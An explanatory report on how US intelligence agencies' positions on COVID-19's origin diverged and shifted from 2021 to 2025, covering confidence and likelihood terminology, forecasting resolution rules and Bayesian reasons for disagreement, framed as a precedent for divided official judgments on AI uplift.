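# Conflicting US intelligence assessments of COVID-19's origin as a precedent for divided authorities on AI uplift

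## What is an intelligence assessment, and what does "low confidence" mean?

Since 2021, US intelligence agencies have disagreed about how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected a human. Some judge that a person caught it naturally from an animal, some that research activity led to the first infection, and others have declined to choose. Their confidence also differs, and some have since changed their answer. The case is a precedent for a newer problem, in which official bodies must judge whether artificial intelligence helps people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and may disagree.

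An intelligence assessment is a written judgment by government analysts about something they cannot settle by direct observation, such as a foreign leader's intentions or an event inside a closed country. The analysts combine secret reporting with public material, fill the gaps with assumptions and state a conclusion. *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren't Scientific Conclusions*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that intelligence conclusions depend on the truthfulness of the sources, while scientific conclusions depend on the data and the coherence of the argument built on them. Outsiders can usually check the data, but they can seldom check the secret reporting.

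### The agencies and their joint assessments

The intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 government organisations, each of which official documents call an "element" or an agency. *Members of the IC*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists two as independent, ODNI itself and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Nine belong to the Department of Defense, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The other seven are part of other departments. They include the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which mainly investigates crimes, and the Department of Energy's intelligence office, which can consult scientists at the national laboratories.

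ODNI was created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It coordinates the other agencies and publishes their joint assessments. Its National Intelligence Council (NIC) does most of the drafting. An older Congressional Research Service report, *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, describes the Council as some 18 senior analysts and policy experts appointed by the director. The Council also took its own position on COVID-19, so the published tallies are easy to misread. The U.S. Intelligence Community's declassified *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, based on information up to August 2021, covers the views of eight agencies plus the Council, not all eighteen intelligence agencies.

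The most formal joint product is the National Intelligence Estimate, and Congressional Research Service (2008) describes how the agencies make one. They start with terms of reference, which set the main issues and assign the drafting. One or more analysts from ODNI or an agency then write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies review it together, which can take a long time, and then the agency heads and the director consider the text.

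Agencies can coordinate on an estimate without agreeing. According to an older CIA account of the process, every member of the intelligence community has the right to dissent from any or all parts of an estimate. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which officials cite as Intelligence Community Directive 203, also requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. So one document can contain several answers, and a sentence that begins "the intelligence community concluded" may not describe a conclusion the agencies share.

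The annexes to the COVID-19 assessment describe the 90-day study behind it, which the President requested. At a kick-off meeting, the agencies agreed on the main questions to answer: whether the outbreak began through contact with an infected animal or through a laboratory-associated incident, whether the virus had been genetically engineered, and whether it was a biological weapon. In June, analysts from across the community met for two days to compare individual reports with each hypothesis. Before drafting began, the Council held a debate in which teams tried to build the best case for each side. Agencies used these sessions to settle their own positions, and the Council put the draft through four rounds of outside review. Reviewers asked, among other things, for more emphasis on points of agreement. The process was simpler for the later report on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the Chinese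 laboratory at the centre of the dispute. The National Intelligence Officer for Weapons of Mass Destruction and Proliferation drafted that report, and the agencies coordinated the text (ODNI, 2023).

This process has since weakened, although officials disagree about how much. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council, which had relied heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Iran and Russia. A CIA spokesperson told them that the agency "participates fully" in the Council's process, and an ODNI official said that output remained close to its historical level. Another version of the story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), quotes an unnamed intelligence official as saying that the CIA has begun to co-author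 some assessments again. Readers of a new joint assessment therefore have reason to check which agencies helped write it.

### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which people conflate in everyday speech. Likelihood is how probable the analysts think a claim is, and confidence is how good they think the basis for that judgment is. An analyst can think a claim is fairly probable but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on two doubtful reports.

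Analysts must express likelihood using a fixed list of terms, each with a range of probabilities. ODNI signed the directive in January 2015 and has amended it since, but the current text still has seven ranges.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
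| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A "likely" in an intelligence document may not reflect a calculation between 55 and 80 percent. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework. That is one person's experience, but the COVID-19 documents show some of the same looseness. Their central phrase, "most likely," describes one origin as more probable than the others and does not appear in the directive's list. If only two explanations are possible, it means any probability above 50 percent.

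The directive gives analysts much less guidance on confidence. They may base it on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. The directive mentions "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but doesn't define high, moderate or low. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The agencies broke this rule in the 2021 COVID-19 assessment when they wrote, in one sentence, that most of them judged "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered".

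Suppose an agency calls a laboratory-associated incident "more likely than not" the origin of the pandemic and adds that it has low confidence in this judgment. "More likely than not" could mean a 55 percent chance or a 75 percent chance. "Low confidence" means that the evidence for the estimate is thin, so one good new report could change it a lot in either direction. It does not mean that the agency thinks the claim is probably false, which its analysts would express as "unlikely".

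Readers also attach different odds to the same phrase. In the survey behind the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts most often took "probably" to mean 75 percent and policymakers 70 percent, while both groups most often put "better than even chance" at 60 percent. A journalist who changes "more likely than not" to "probably" raises the estimate by 10 points or more for many readers.

The labels can also exaggerate a disagreement or hide one. If one agency put the laboratory hypothesis at 52 percent and another put it at 48, both should report a roughly even chance under the directive's terms. If they instead reported which explanation was "most likely", they would give opposite answers despite holding nearly the same view, while a third agency at 85 percent would give the same answer as the one at 52. These numbers are invented. Neither the 2021 assessment nor the 2023 report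 gives percentages for the two origins, so outsiders cannot tell how far apart the agencies are.

Confidence levels are even harder to compare across agencies. In a paper with information up to April 2019, researchers at the intelligence community's own college, National Intelligence University (2024), trace the problem to the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty. The 2007 version of Directive 203 then required analysts to state their confidence, but it didn't define the term either. Most agencies adopted the Council's three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All emphasized the quality of the sources most, and some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question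 or the chance of deception. The separate-sentence rule followed after senior readers complained of confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. So when one agency reports moderate confidence and another reports low confidence, the difference may come from their criteria as well as from the evidence.

Scientific American's article quotes the standard wording for low confidence. The label applies when information is of uncertain credibility or plausibility, when it is too fragmented or poorly corroborated to support solid inferences, or when sources are of questionable reliability. A reader therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether the analysts had bad sources or too few.

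Likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent. The National Intelligence University paper illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly say, with moderate confidence, that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow". Saying with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade is nonsense, because nobody can be nearly sure of something on evidence they distrust. Low confidence therefore goes naturally with a likelihood of 55 or 75 percent, but hardly at all with an extreme one such as 97 percent.

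### What the two hypotheses cover

The agencies compare a natural origin with a laboratory-associated incident, and both terms have narrower or wider meanings than the ones in public debate.

A natural origin means that the first infected person caught the virus through natural exposure to an animal. The animal carried either SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, or a close progenitor, which the agencies say would probably be more than 99 percent similar to SARS-CoV-2. The person might have been a hunter, a farmer or a market trader. Under this hypothesis, the infection need not have happened in Wuhan, let alone at the city's Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market, to which investigators traced many early cases.

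A laboratory-associated incident is one that happens in a biological research facility *or during research-related sampling*. The term therefore covers more than many people mean by "lab leak". If a scientist catches a virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave and carries it home, the agencies class this as a laboratory-associated incident, even though no laboratory has leaked and nobody has altered the virus. If a villager caught the same virus from the same bat while sheltering in the cave, the agencies would class it as a natural origin, because the villager was not there for research.

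The term "laboratory-associated incident" does not specify whether the virus was engineered. The agencies treat that as a separate question, and they distinguish genetic engineering, in which somebody deliberately edits a genome, from laboratory adaptation, in which a virus mutates as researchers pass it repeatedly through cells or animals. An agency can hold that the pandemic began with a laboratory-associated incident and that the virus was entirely natural. The definition does not specify an institution either. The 2021 assessment describes the laboratory hypothesis as involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology "or other researchers". An agency that supports this hypothesis may therefore not be claiming that the virus was engineered or that it escaped from one particular building.

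### Forecasting questions and AI uplift

In a forecasting question, people estimate the probability of a future event that an organiser can later check. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, participants enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. On prediction markets, they buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens. Both require somebody to eventually declare an outcome, which is easy for an election but not for the origin of a pandemic, because the truth about the origin may never become public.

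Organisers get round this by appointing a resolution authority, the body or document whose statement settles the question. The choice changes what people are forecasting. If ODNI is the authority for a question about COVID-19's origin, participants are estimating the chance that ODNI will say by a certain date that the virus came from a laboratory, rather than the chance that it did. Somebody could be nearly convinced of a natural origin and still, without contradiction, expect ODNI to favour a laboratory origin.

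The resolution rule is the written test for deciding whether the authority's statement resolves a question as yes or no. For example, a question might resolve yes if "US intelligence concludes" that a laboratory-associated incident caused the pandemic. That rule does not specify whether one agency is enough or a majority must agree, or whether a low-confidence judgment counts as a conclusion. If the rule does not fit what happens, the organiser may annul the question, closing it without a yes or no. Metaculus uses the label "Ambiguous" for one such case.

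AI uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without it. It is harder to establish than the system's raw ability because it requires comparing two situations. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and that 35 out of 100 comparable novices can do so when they also have an AI model. The uplift on that task is 15 percentage points. For experts it might be close to zero, even if the model's answers were just as good. A judgment about uplift therefore has to specify the attacker, the task and the tools the attacker would have had anyway. Two competent bodies that specify these differently can reach different answers about the same model.

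## Which agency said what, and when?

Eight agencies and the National Intelligence Council have stated positions on COVID-19's origin in joint documents. Three of those documents cover the whole group: a summary that ODNI published in August 2021, a report it declassified in June 2023, and a memo that the Council wrote in January 2025 and ODNI released, with deletions, in 2026. Between the 2021 summary and the 2025 memo, two undecided agencies came to favour a laboratory-associated incident. The number of bodies favouring a natural origin was five in both years.

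The table gives each position with its confidence level. ODNI did not name any agencies in 2021, so the agency names in that column come from later disclosures.

| Body | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | Natural, low | Natural, level not given | Natural, level not public |
| Four unnamed agencies | Natural, low | Natural, level not given | Natural, level not public |
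| FBI | Laboratory, moderate | Laboratory, level not given | Laboratory, reportedly moderate |
| Energy Department | Undecided | Laboratory, level not given (low in press reports) | Laboratory, reportedly low |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | Presumably undecided |
| **Natural–laboratory–undecided** | **5–1–3** | **5–2–2** | **5–3–1** |

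Published accounts of the January 2025 memo give positions for eight of the nine bodies. We infer that the ninth is still undecided because nobody has reported that it has chosen a side since 2023.

### August 2021: five, one and three

ODNI released the key findings of the 90-day study on 27 August 2021 and a fuller declassified version on 29 October, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases declassified COVID-19 assessment*. The President and other policymakers had received the classified text before the October release.

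In the August summary, ODNI reported that four agencies and the Council thought, with low confidence, that the most likely origin was natural exposure to an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that the most likely origin was a laboratory-associated incident. It thought the incident probably happened while staff of the Wuhan Institute of Virology were running experiments, handling animals or collecting samples. Three agencies could not settle on either explanation without more information.

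Analysts at the three undecided agencies disagreed. Some favoured a natural origin, others a laboratory origin, and some thought the two equally likely. An agency can therefore be undecided because its analysts disagree, even if few of them think the odds are close to even.

All the agencies considered both explanations plausible. They also agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon, that Chinese officials did not know about it before the outbreak, and that the first small-scale human exposure happened no later than November 2019. Two agencies thought there was too little evidence to judge whether the virus had been genetically engineered. The agencies said that to give a firmer answer on the origin, they would need to learn exactly how a person caught the virus from an animal, or find that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close progenitor before the pandemic.

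The October version gave more of the reasoning. CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China* described it as a 17-page document with the same positions as in August and no new insight into how or where the virus emerged.

### February 2023: one agency moves, another gives its name

On 26 February 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Energy Department, previously undecided, now favored a laboratory origin with low confidence. The judgment appeared in a classified report for the White House and key lawmakers, which people who had read it described to the newspaper (Fortune, 2023). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said there was "a variety of views" among the agencies and that a number of them lacked the information to be sure (KFF Health News, *Energy Department Shifts Assessment On Covid Origins To ‘Likely’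 Lab Leak*).

Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said publicly in the same month that his agency thought the virus had "most likely" escaped from a laboratory, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. His statement publicly tied the FBI to a judgment it had already reported with moderate confidence in 2021, so the tally of agencies did not change. Anyone following the news that February would have heard two agencies endorse a laboratory origin, although only one of them had changed its position.

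Even the Energy Department's change of position may have been smaller than it looked. U.S. Right to Know, a nonprofit newsroom and research group that has sued several agencies for their records, obtained internal emails from the department. The emails show that in August 2022, Republican members of the House intelligence committee were confused by differences between the Council's classified report and a question-and-answer document that the department had written to accompany it. A department official admitted that "we clearly traded too much clarity for brevity". In *Energy Department’s lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence, records suggest*, U.S. Right to Know infers that the 2023 announcement may have clarified what the department's analysts had concluded all along.

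James Erdman, a CIA officer who worked on a declassification task force for the Director of National Intelligence, gives a different account. In Senate testimony that Paul and Johnson (2026) forwarded to the CIA's director, he said that the department changed its assessment in January 2023 because of information that had surfaced in 2022. His testimony supports the ordinary reading that the department changed its mind, though Erdman is a single witness and believes that intelligence officials covered up a laboratory origin.

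If the U.S. Department of Energy's analysts already favoured a laboratory origin in 2021, the true count was 5–2–2 from the start. The readable emails do not establish that, so the table keeps the official label. The department's assessment might settle the matter, but the public has only fragments of it. In a letter answering U.S. Right to Know's request for its latest assessment, the department identified three documents and withheld parts of all three, mainly to protect intelligence sources and methods (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

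### June 2023: names without confidence levels

In 2023, Congress passed the COVID-19 Origin Act, which required the intelligence community to declassify what it knew about links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the pandemic. The resulting report, declassified on 23 June, was the first joint document to name agencies alongside their positions. ODNI wrote that the Energy Department and the FBI favoured a laboratory-associated incident "for different reasons", and that the CIA and one unnamed agency could not determine the origin. The National Intelligence Council and four other unnamed agencies still favoured a natural origin.

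The June report gives no confidence level for any position on the origin. It omits that the Energy Department's confidence was reportedly low and the FBI's moderate, and that the agencies favoring a natural origin had reported low confidence two years earlier. U.S. Right to Know's article on the Energy Department wrongly attributes the levels "low" and "moderate" to the June report, and counts two undecided agencies in 2021 instead of three.

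Between 2021 and 2023, the agencies moved closer to agreeing that the virus was not genetically engineered, even as one more of them came to favour a laboratory-associated incident. In 2021, most had judged with low confidence that it probably was not engineered. By 2023, almost all judged that it was not, and the report dropped the word "probably". Most also judged that researchers had not adapted the virus in a laboratory, while some could not tell. Neither of the 2021 conditions for a firmer answer had been met. ODNI wrote that it still had no indication that the Institute had held the virus or a close progenitor before the pandemic.

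The agencies were putting little effort into the question by then, according to a second memo that ODNI later released. A National Intelligence Officer sent it to Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, on 30 October 2023 to describe work on the remaining gaps. Justin Hart, who argues for a laboratory origin in his newsletter Rational Ground, quotes several passages. According to these passages, no staff with relevant expertise were working solely on COVID-19's origins, the Department of Homeland Security had no reports on the subject under way or planned, and the Council listed "no specific action planned" for the first two gaps. Hart chose passages that suit his case, and one agency's entire entry remains blacked out, so the memo may describe more activity than he quotes.

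### January 2025: the CIA chooses

The Council's next full statement of positions was "Updated IC Assessments of COVID-19 Origins", a 14-page memo dated 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the CIA had joined the FBI and the Energy Department in favouring a laboratory origin, while four agencies and the Council continued to favour a natural one. The agencies still considered both explanations plausible.

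The public learned the CIA's position eight days later, from a spokesperson's statement rather than the memo. John Ratcliffe became the agency's director on Thursday 23 January and ordered the release of its assessment that Saturday (for the date, see Fortune, 2025). The spokesperson told CBS News that the CIA judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. The agency had reached this view under the previous director, William Burns, without new intelligence. The statement compared two explanations and said that both remained plausible. The headline, "most likely originated from a lab leak", is stronger and narrower, because "research-related" includes infections during field sampling.

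The memo also uses the phrase "research-related incident", where the 2021 and 2023 documents use "laboratory-associated incident". According to Hart, a footnote in the memo says the new phrase was for clarity and did not reflect a change in the FBI's assessment. Without it, a reader comparing the documents might have thought the FBI had broadened its claim.

U.S. Right to Know asked for ODNI's newer assessments in May 2025 and sued in July. ODNI sent it the two memos on 16 June 2026, with large parts blacked out, and then a version with fewer deletions on 10 November 2026. Hart's newsletter describes the changes, which include the restored sentence "CIA has low confidence in this judgment". ODNI had withheld that sentence in June even though the CIA itself had announced its low confidence in January 2025. More substantial deletions remain, including nine entire pages of the file and the CIA's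 planned actions on the origins question.

According to the memo, two agencies also "have changed their confidence levels in some of their judgments because of new reporting". ODNI has not disclosed which agencies or judgments these were, or whether confidence rose or fell. The judgments may concern genetic engineering instead of the origin, and either agency could be one that ODNI has already named. The low confidence that the natural-origin group reported in 2021 may therefore be out of date for some of its members, so the table does not carry it forward. A count of positions would not show such a change, although a move from low to moderate confidence could matter as much to a policymaker as one more agency on either side.

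The Council also disclosed that the intelligence community planned to set up a new panel of outside experts to independently study the pandemic's origins. U.S. Right to Know notes that the readable text does not name the members and that it is unclear whether officials ever created the panel or finished a study.

### The agencies without names

Five of the eight agencies remain officially unnamed: the four that favour a natural origin and the one that was undecided in 2023. Two documents suggest who they might be. ODNI's letter accompanying the June 2026 release lists the agencies that withheld text from the two memos (ODNI, 2026). Besides the three already named, these were the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the State Department. Erdman's testimony, which lists the bodies whose positions the joint documents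 separated, adds the National Security Agency.

Together, the two lists give five candidates for the five unnamed agencies. The match is suggestive but proves little, because an agency can withhold text for reasons unrelated to its position, such as having supplied a report that the memo cites. The lists also do not show which of the five was undecided. U.S. Right to Know describes the Defense Intelligence Agency as the one believed to be undecided, and cites records in which that agency found a laboratory origin plausible. But every agency in the joint assessments calls both origins plausible, including those that favour a natural one.

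Because the agencies are unnamed, it is also hard to confirm that the same four have favoured a natural origin throughout. The changes in the tally are consistent with this, since the Energy Department's departure reduced the number of undecided agencies from three to two, and the CIA's then reduced it to one. According to the January 2025 memo, the four "continue to assess" that natural contact was most likely. Two agencies could have swapped places before June 2023 without altering the totals, but nothing in the record suggests that they did.

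It is debatable whether the Council should count as a ninth body, because its vote is counted alongside those of the agencies whose work it combines. In the testimony that Paul and Johnson forwarded, Erdman said that a senior Council officer had admitted in an email that an independent position was not standard practice. He also said that the Council settled its view by a vote in the office responsible, where five of six people favoured a natural origin. Without the Council, the counts are 4–1–3, 4–2–2 and 4–3–1, so the natural-origin group's lead among the agencies had shrunk from three to one by 2025, although no agency had left the group.

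### When they decided and when the public found out

The agencies made their judgments in a different order from the news reports about them, which covered the Energy Department first, then the FBI and then the CIA. Erdman dates the FBI's judgment to March 2021, before the 90-day study began. The public learned in August 2021 that one agency had made this judgment, but did not learn that it was the FBI until February 2023.

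Erdman dates the Energy Department's change to January 2023, so the press reported it within two months. ODNI confirmed it in June. The June report also drew on a joint update that the agencies had made in March, so the positions in it were three months old.

The sources disagree about when the CIA changed its position. Erdman says it did so in November 2024, but officials told CBS News that Sullivan ordered a classified review of the evidence in December and asked the intelligence community to form a conclusion. The CIA may have decided before that review, or one of the dates may be wrong. The memo shows that the judgment existed by 17 January 2025, so the public waited between eight days and about twelve weeks to hear of it. The two changes in confidence had also happened by 17 January, but they became public only in June 2026, seventeen months later.

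Some changes of position may never have appeared in a joint document. Erdman alleges that the CIA held a laboratory judgment in August 2021 and dropped it less than three weeks before ODNI published its summary. If he is right, one agency moved away from the laboratory hypothesis and no published tally recorded it. Hart's observation that every agency known to have changed its position moved towards a laboratory origin would then be accurate only for the positions ODNI published.

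### After January 2025

ODNI has since made a much stronger claim outside the joint process. On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, released documents on an ODNI web page headed *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The page refers to the virus's "lab-leak origins" as a fact and accuses Anthony Fauci, the former head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, of helping to suppress them. Fauci has called accusations that he covered up the virus's origins "preposterous" (Çebi Demir, 2026, *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*).

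The release followed a December 2025 law that gave the intelligence community 180 days to review its material on the pandemic's origins and publish more of it. The release came two days after the deadline, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists 67 items. Most are emails, and the rest include scientific papers, letters, diplomatic cables and a May 2020 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Livermore's analysts argued that the Wuhan Institute had the capabilities and research activities a laboratory origin would require, but they did not conclude that a leak had happened.

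The index contains no new joint assessment. Çebi Demir wrote the day after the release that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion, and South Asian Herald (2026) also reported no new consensus. ODNI thus had two incompatible statements in public view within days of each other. Its web page presented a laboratory origin as established, while the memo it had just sent to U.S. Right to Know showed that most of the nine bodies favoured a natural origin.

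The January 2025 memo is the latest known statement of all the agencies' positions, since no later joint assessment had come to light by the end of November 2026. More of the underlying records may not be released soon. According to Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, ODNI maintains that it cannot release any more, but a retired CIA officer who helped review the intelligence disputes this. He says the reports he saw were still readable after officials had removed the sensitive parts.

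## Why did agencies with much the same evidence disagree?

Most of the agencies shared the same evidence, but ODNI wrote in both 2021 and 2023 that they disagreed largely because they gave different weight to intelligence reporting, scientific publications and the gaps in both. Some members of Congress suspected that the agencies did not all have the same evidence. According to an official's notes on a House intelligence committee briefing in September 2021, more than one member asked whether the FBI had information it had not shared, and another asked whether the FBI was an equal and honest partner. Two of the briefers said that it was, "despite some of our issues with FBI".

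Those notes are among the documents that ODNI (2026) released to support its accusations against Anthony Fauci. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, argues that the documents don't support the accusations and instead show analysts weighing rival claims and asking for evidence. Officials chose the documents to make a case, so the documents can show how some analysts reasoned but not how typical that reasoning was.

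### The case for each origin

In the fuller assessment of October 2021, the U.S. Intelligence Community presented a case for each origin. Analysts who favoured a natural origin noted that the earlier coronaviruses that cause SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome both came from animals. They also pointed to the many ways a person in China could catch such a virus. Wuhan's markets sold dozens of species, including raccoon dogs and masked palm civets, often in poor conditions. Farms elsewhere in Hubei province bred minks and raccoon dogs, both of which SARS-CoV-2 can infect. These analysts thought that hunters, farmers and merchants, who have frequent contact with animals, were more likely to have caught the virus than a scientist on a sampling trip.

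They also gave weight to signs that Chinese officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak. The Wuhan Institute of Virology seems to have started working on COVID-19 only after patients had fallen ill, which suggested that its staff had not known about the virus before then. Some analysts added that a laboratory would have noticed a suspected exposure sooner than China's disease surveillance system would have noticed an infection elsewhere. Nobody had identified the animal source, which was the main weakness in their case, but they replied that in earlier outbreaks the search had often taken years and had sometimes failed.

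The FBI, and some analysts at the undecided agencies, started from the Institute's research. Its scientists worked with bat coronaviruses, collected samples from species known to carry close relatives of SARS-CoV-2 and, judging by their own publications, did not always take adequate precautions. According to ODNI's 2023 report, for example, researchers as of January 2019 were experimenting on SARS-like coronaviruses at biosafety level 2, the second-lowest of four levels, despite warnings early that year that this was dangerous.

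These analysts also found the location suggestive. The first recorded clusters of cases were all in Wuhan, while the virus's closest known relatives came from bats in the distant province of Yunnan. Institute researchers collected samples throughout China, so they could have brought the virus to the city.

The agencies had no indication that the Institute had ever held SARS-CoV-2 or a close ancestor, which weakened the case for a laboratory origin. The nearest match ODNI identified among the Institute's samples, a bat virus called RaTG13, is 96.2 percent similar to SARS-CoV-2, and the agencies would expect a direct ancestor to be more than 99 percent similar. Analysts who favoured a laboratory origin replied that a researcher could have caught a virus that nobody had sequenced, perhaps without feeling ill. In that case, Chinese investigators might have found no evidence either.

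### Evidence that fits both stories

The agencies call information "diagnostic" if it helps analysts distinguish between the two hypotheses, which even alarming information may not do. They blamed their disagreement, and the low confidence of most of their judgments, on the "lack of diagnosticity" of their information.

At the two-day meeting in June 2021, analysts found that most of the reporting was consistent with both hypotheses, and they judged that the rest was not credible. Credible reports could still make one origin somewhat more probable than the other, but none of them ruled either out.

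For example, several researchers at the Institute fell ill in autumn 2019, but ODNI concluded in 2023 that the illnesses neither supported nor refuted either hypothesis. The researchers' symptoms were consistent with colds or allergies, some were not typical of COVID-19, and some of the researchers had confirmed cases of other illnesses. The illnesses would be evidence for a laboratory origin only if they were more probable given that origin than without it, and some staff at a large institute fall ill every autumn.

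Both sides also cited Wuhan's distance from Yunnan. Analysts who favoured a laboratory origin thought it suggested that researchers had carried the virus to Wuhan. Their opponents pointed to the original SARS virus, whose closest known bat relative also came from Yunnan, although the first detected human outbreak was hundreds of kilometres away in Guangdong. Trade and transport can evidently move a virus that far without researchers being involved.

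Chinese officials' lack of foreknowledge is good evidence against a laboratory accident that somebody noticed and reported, but weak evidence against one that nobody noticed. The agencies thought that if the pandemic did begin with a laboratory-associated incident, the officials were probably unaware of it for the first few months. The strength of this evidence against a laboratory origin therefore depends on how often laboratory infections go unnoticed, and the assessment gives no estimate of that.

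The agencies could give a firmer answer if investigators traced an infection to an animal or proved that a Wuhan laboratory had already held the virus or a close progenitor. They also described lesser clues. Evidence that the earliest patients had worked in the animal trade or spent time in rural areas would point to a natural origin. Records of coronavirus research in China could reveal a laboratory-associated incident. In an annex, the agencies listed questions they wanted answered, such as how investigators had traced the first patients' contacts and which animals had been present at four named Wuhan markets.

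Almost all of this evidence would have to come from China, and the agencies expected its government to keep obstructing investigations. Some of it may no longer exist, because farmers may have slaughtered any infected animals before anyone tested them. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the agencies thought they might never identify the origin.

### How the same evidence can lead to opposite answers

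When the evidence is weak, an analyst's conclusion depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence would be under one hypothesis than under the other. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a strength of 1 and gives no reason to shift toward either.

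Suppose two agencies agree that their evidence is twice as probable if the pandemic began with a laboratory-associated incident as if it began naturally. One agency starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a natural origin because of the record of past outbreaks. The evidence halves those odds to 2 to 1, so it finishes at 67 percent for a natural origin. The other agency starts with even odds and finishes at 67 percent for a laboratory origin. A third agency that started at 2 to 1 for a natural origin would finish undecided.

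| Starting odds, natural to laboratory | After evidence favouring a laboratory by 2 to 1 | After evidence favouring a laboratory by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 67% natural | 96% laboratory |
| 2 to 1 | 50% each | 98% laboratory |
| 1 to 1 | 67% laboratory | 99% laboratory |

The numbers are invented, but the middle column shows how analysts who read the evidence identically could still reach all three of the answers that agencies gave in August 2021. In the right-hand column, strongly diagnostic evidence brings all three agencies to the same answer. A laboratory record of the virus from before the outbreak might be that strong.

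A March 2020 email, also among the documents that ODNI (2026) released, illustrates one starting belief. Its writer, someone at the National Intelligence Council, advised colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before concluding that research had produced the virus. The writer thought the simplest explanation was the best guide and that an infection acquired in a high-containment laboratory would be "extraordinary". That last judgment assumed high containment, but the Institute did some of its SARS-like work at biosafety level 2. An analyst who knew this might reasonably have started from different odds.

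Agencies can also start from the same odds and disagree about the strength of the evidence, especially when the evidence is a failure to find something, such as an animal source for the virus. Suppose two analysts start with even odds and assume that a laboratory origin would leave no animal source to find. The first thinks that if the origin was natural, investigators would have had a 50 percent chance of finding the source by now. Their failure therefore halves the odds of a natural origin, lowering its probability from 50 to 33 percent. The second thinks the chance was 10 percent, so the probability falls only to 47 percent.

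People involved in the dispute hold views much like these. Analysts who favoured a natural origin said some searches never succeed. A House subcommittee investigating the pandemic concluded in December 2024 that evidence of a natural origin would already have surfaced, according to an internal email in ODNI's release.

Analysts could also disagree about how strongly the lack of any record of SARS-CoV-2 at the Institute counts against a laboratory origin. The Institute collected eight coronaviruses from a mineshaft in Yunnan in 2015 but did not fully disclose them until 2021. An analyst who regards the delay as concealment will give the lack of a record little weight, while one who thinks scientists are often slow to publish may give it more.

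The agencies have not published any such calculation, and their analysts may never have made one. But the example helps explain how the CIA could change its answer without new intelligence, as Fortune reported it did. If an agency is close to even odds, a slight change in how it weighs old evidence can change its answer.

### What the Energy Department's laboratories added

The agencies also differ in what they can find out for themselves. The Energy Department has national laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, but its intelligence office may collect information only openly or from public sources under Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work. The office therefore depends on other agencies for secret reporting.

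Livermore's assessment of 27 May 2020 combined the laboratory's own science with other agencies' intelligence. ODNI lists it as "COVID-19 Lab Modification Conditions Present at WIV" (the Wuhan Institute of Virology). Livermore's intelligence arm prepared it using genomic analysis of the virus, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in ForexLive's *US report says theory that COVID-19 virus leaked from a Chinese lab*. U.S. Right to Know, citing the declassified text, reports that the assessment also drew on information from the CIA.

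The analysts identified four conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus:

- access to a virus closely related to SARS-CoV-2
- a laboratory system for modifying coronaviruses
- experiments involving ACE2, the human cell receptor to which the virus attaches
- biosafety failures or accidents in coronavirus work.

They judged that all four were present at the Institute in mid-to-late 2019, but did not conclude that a release had occurred.

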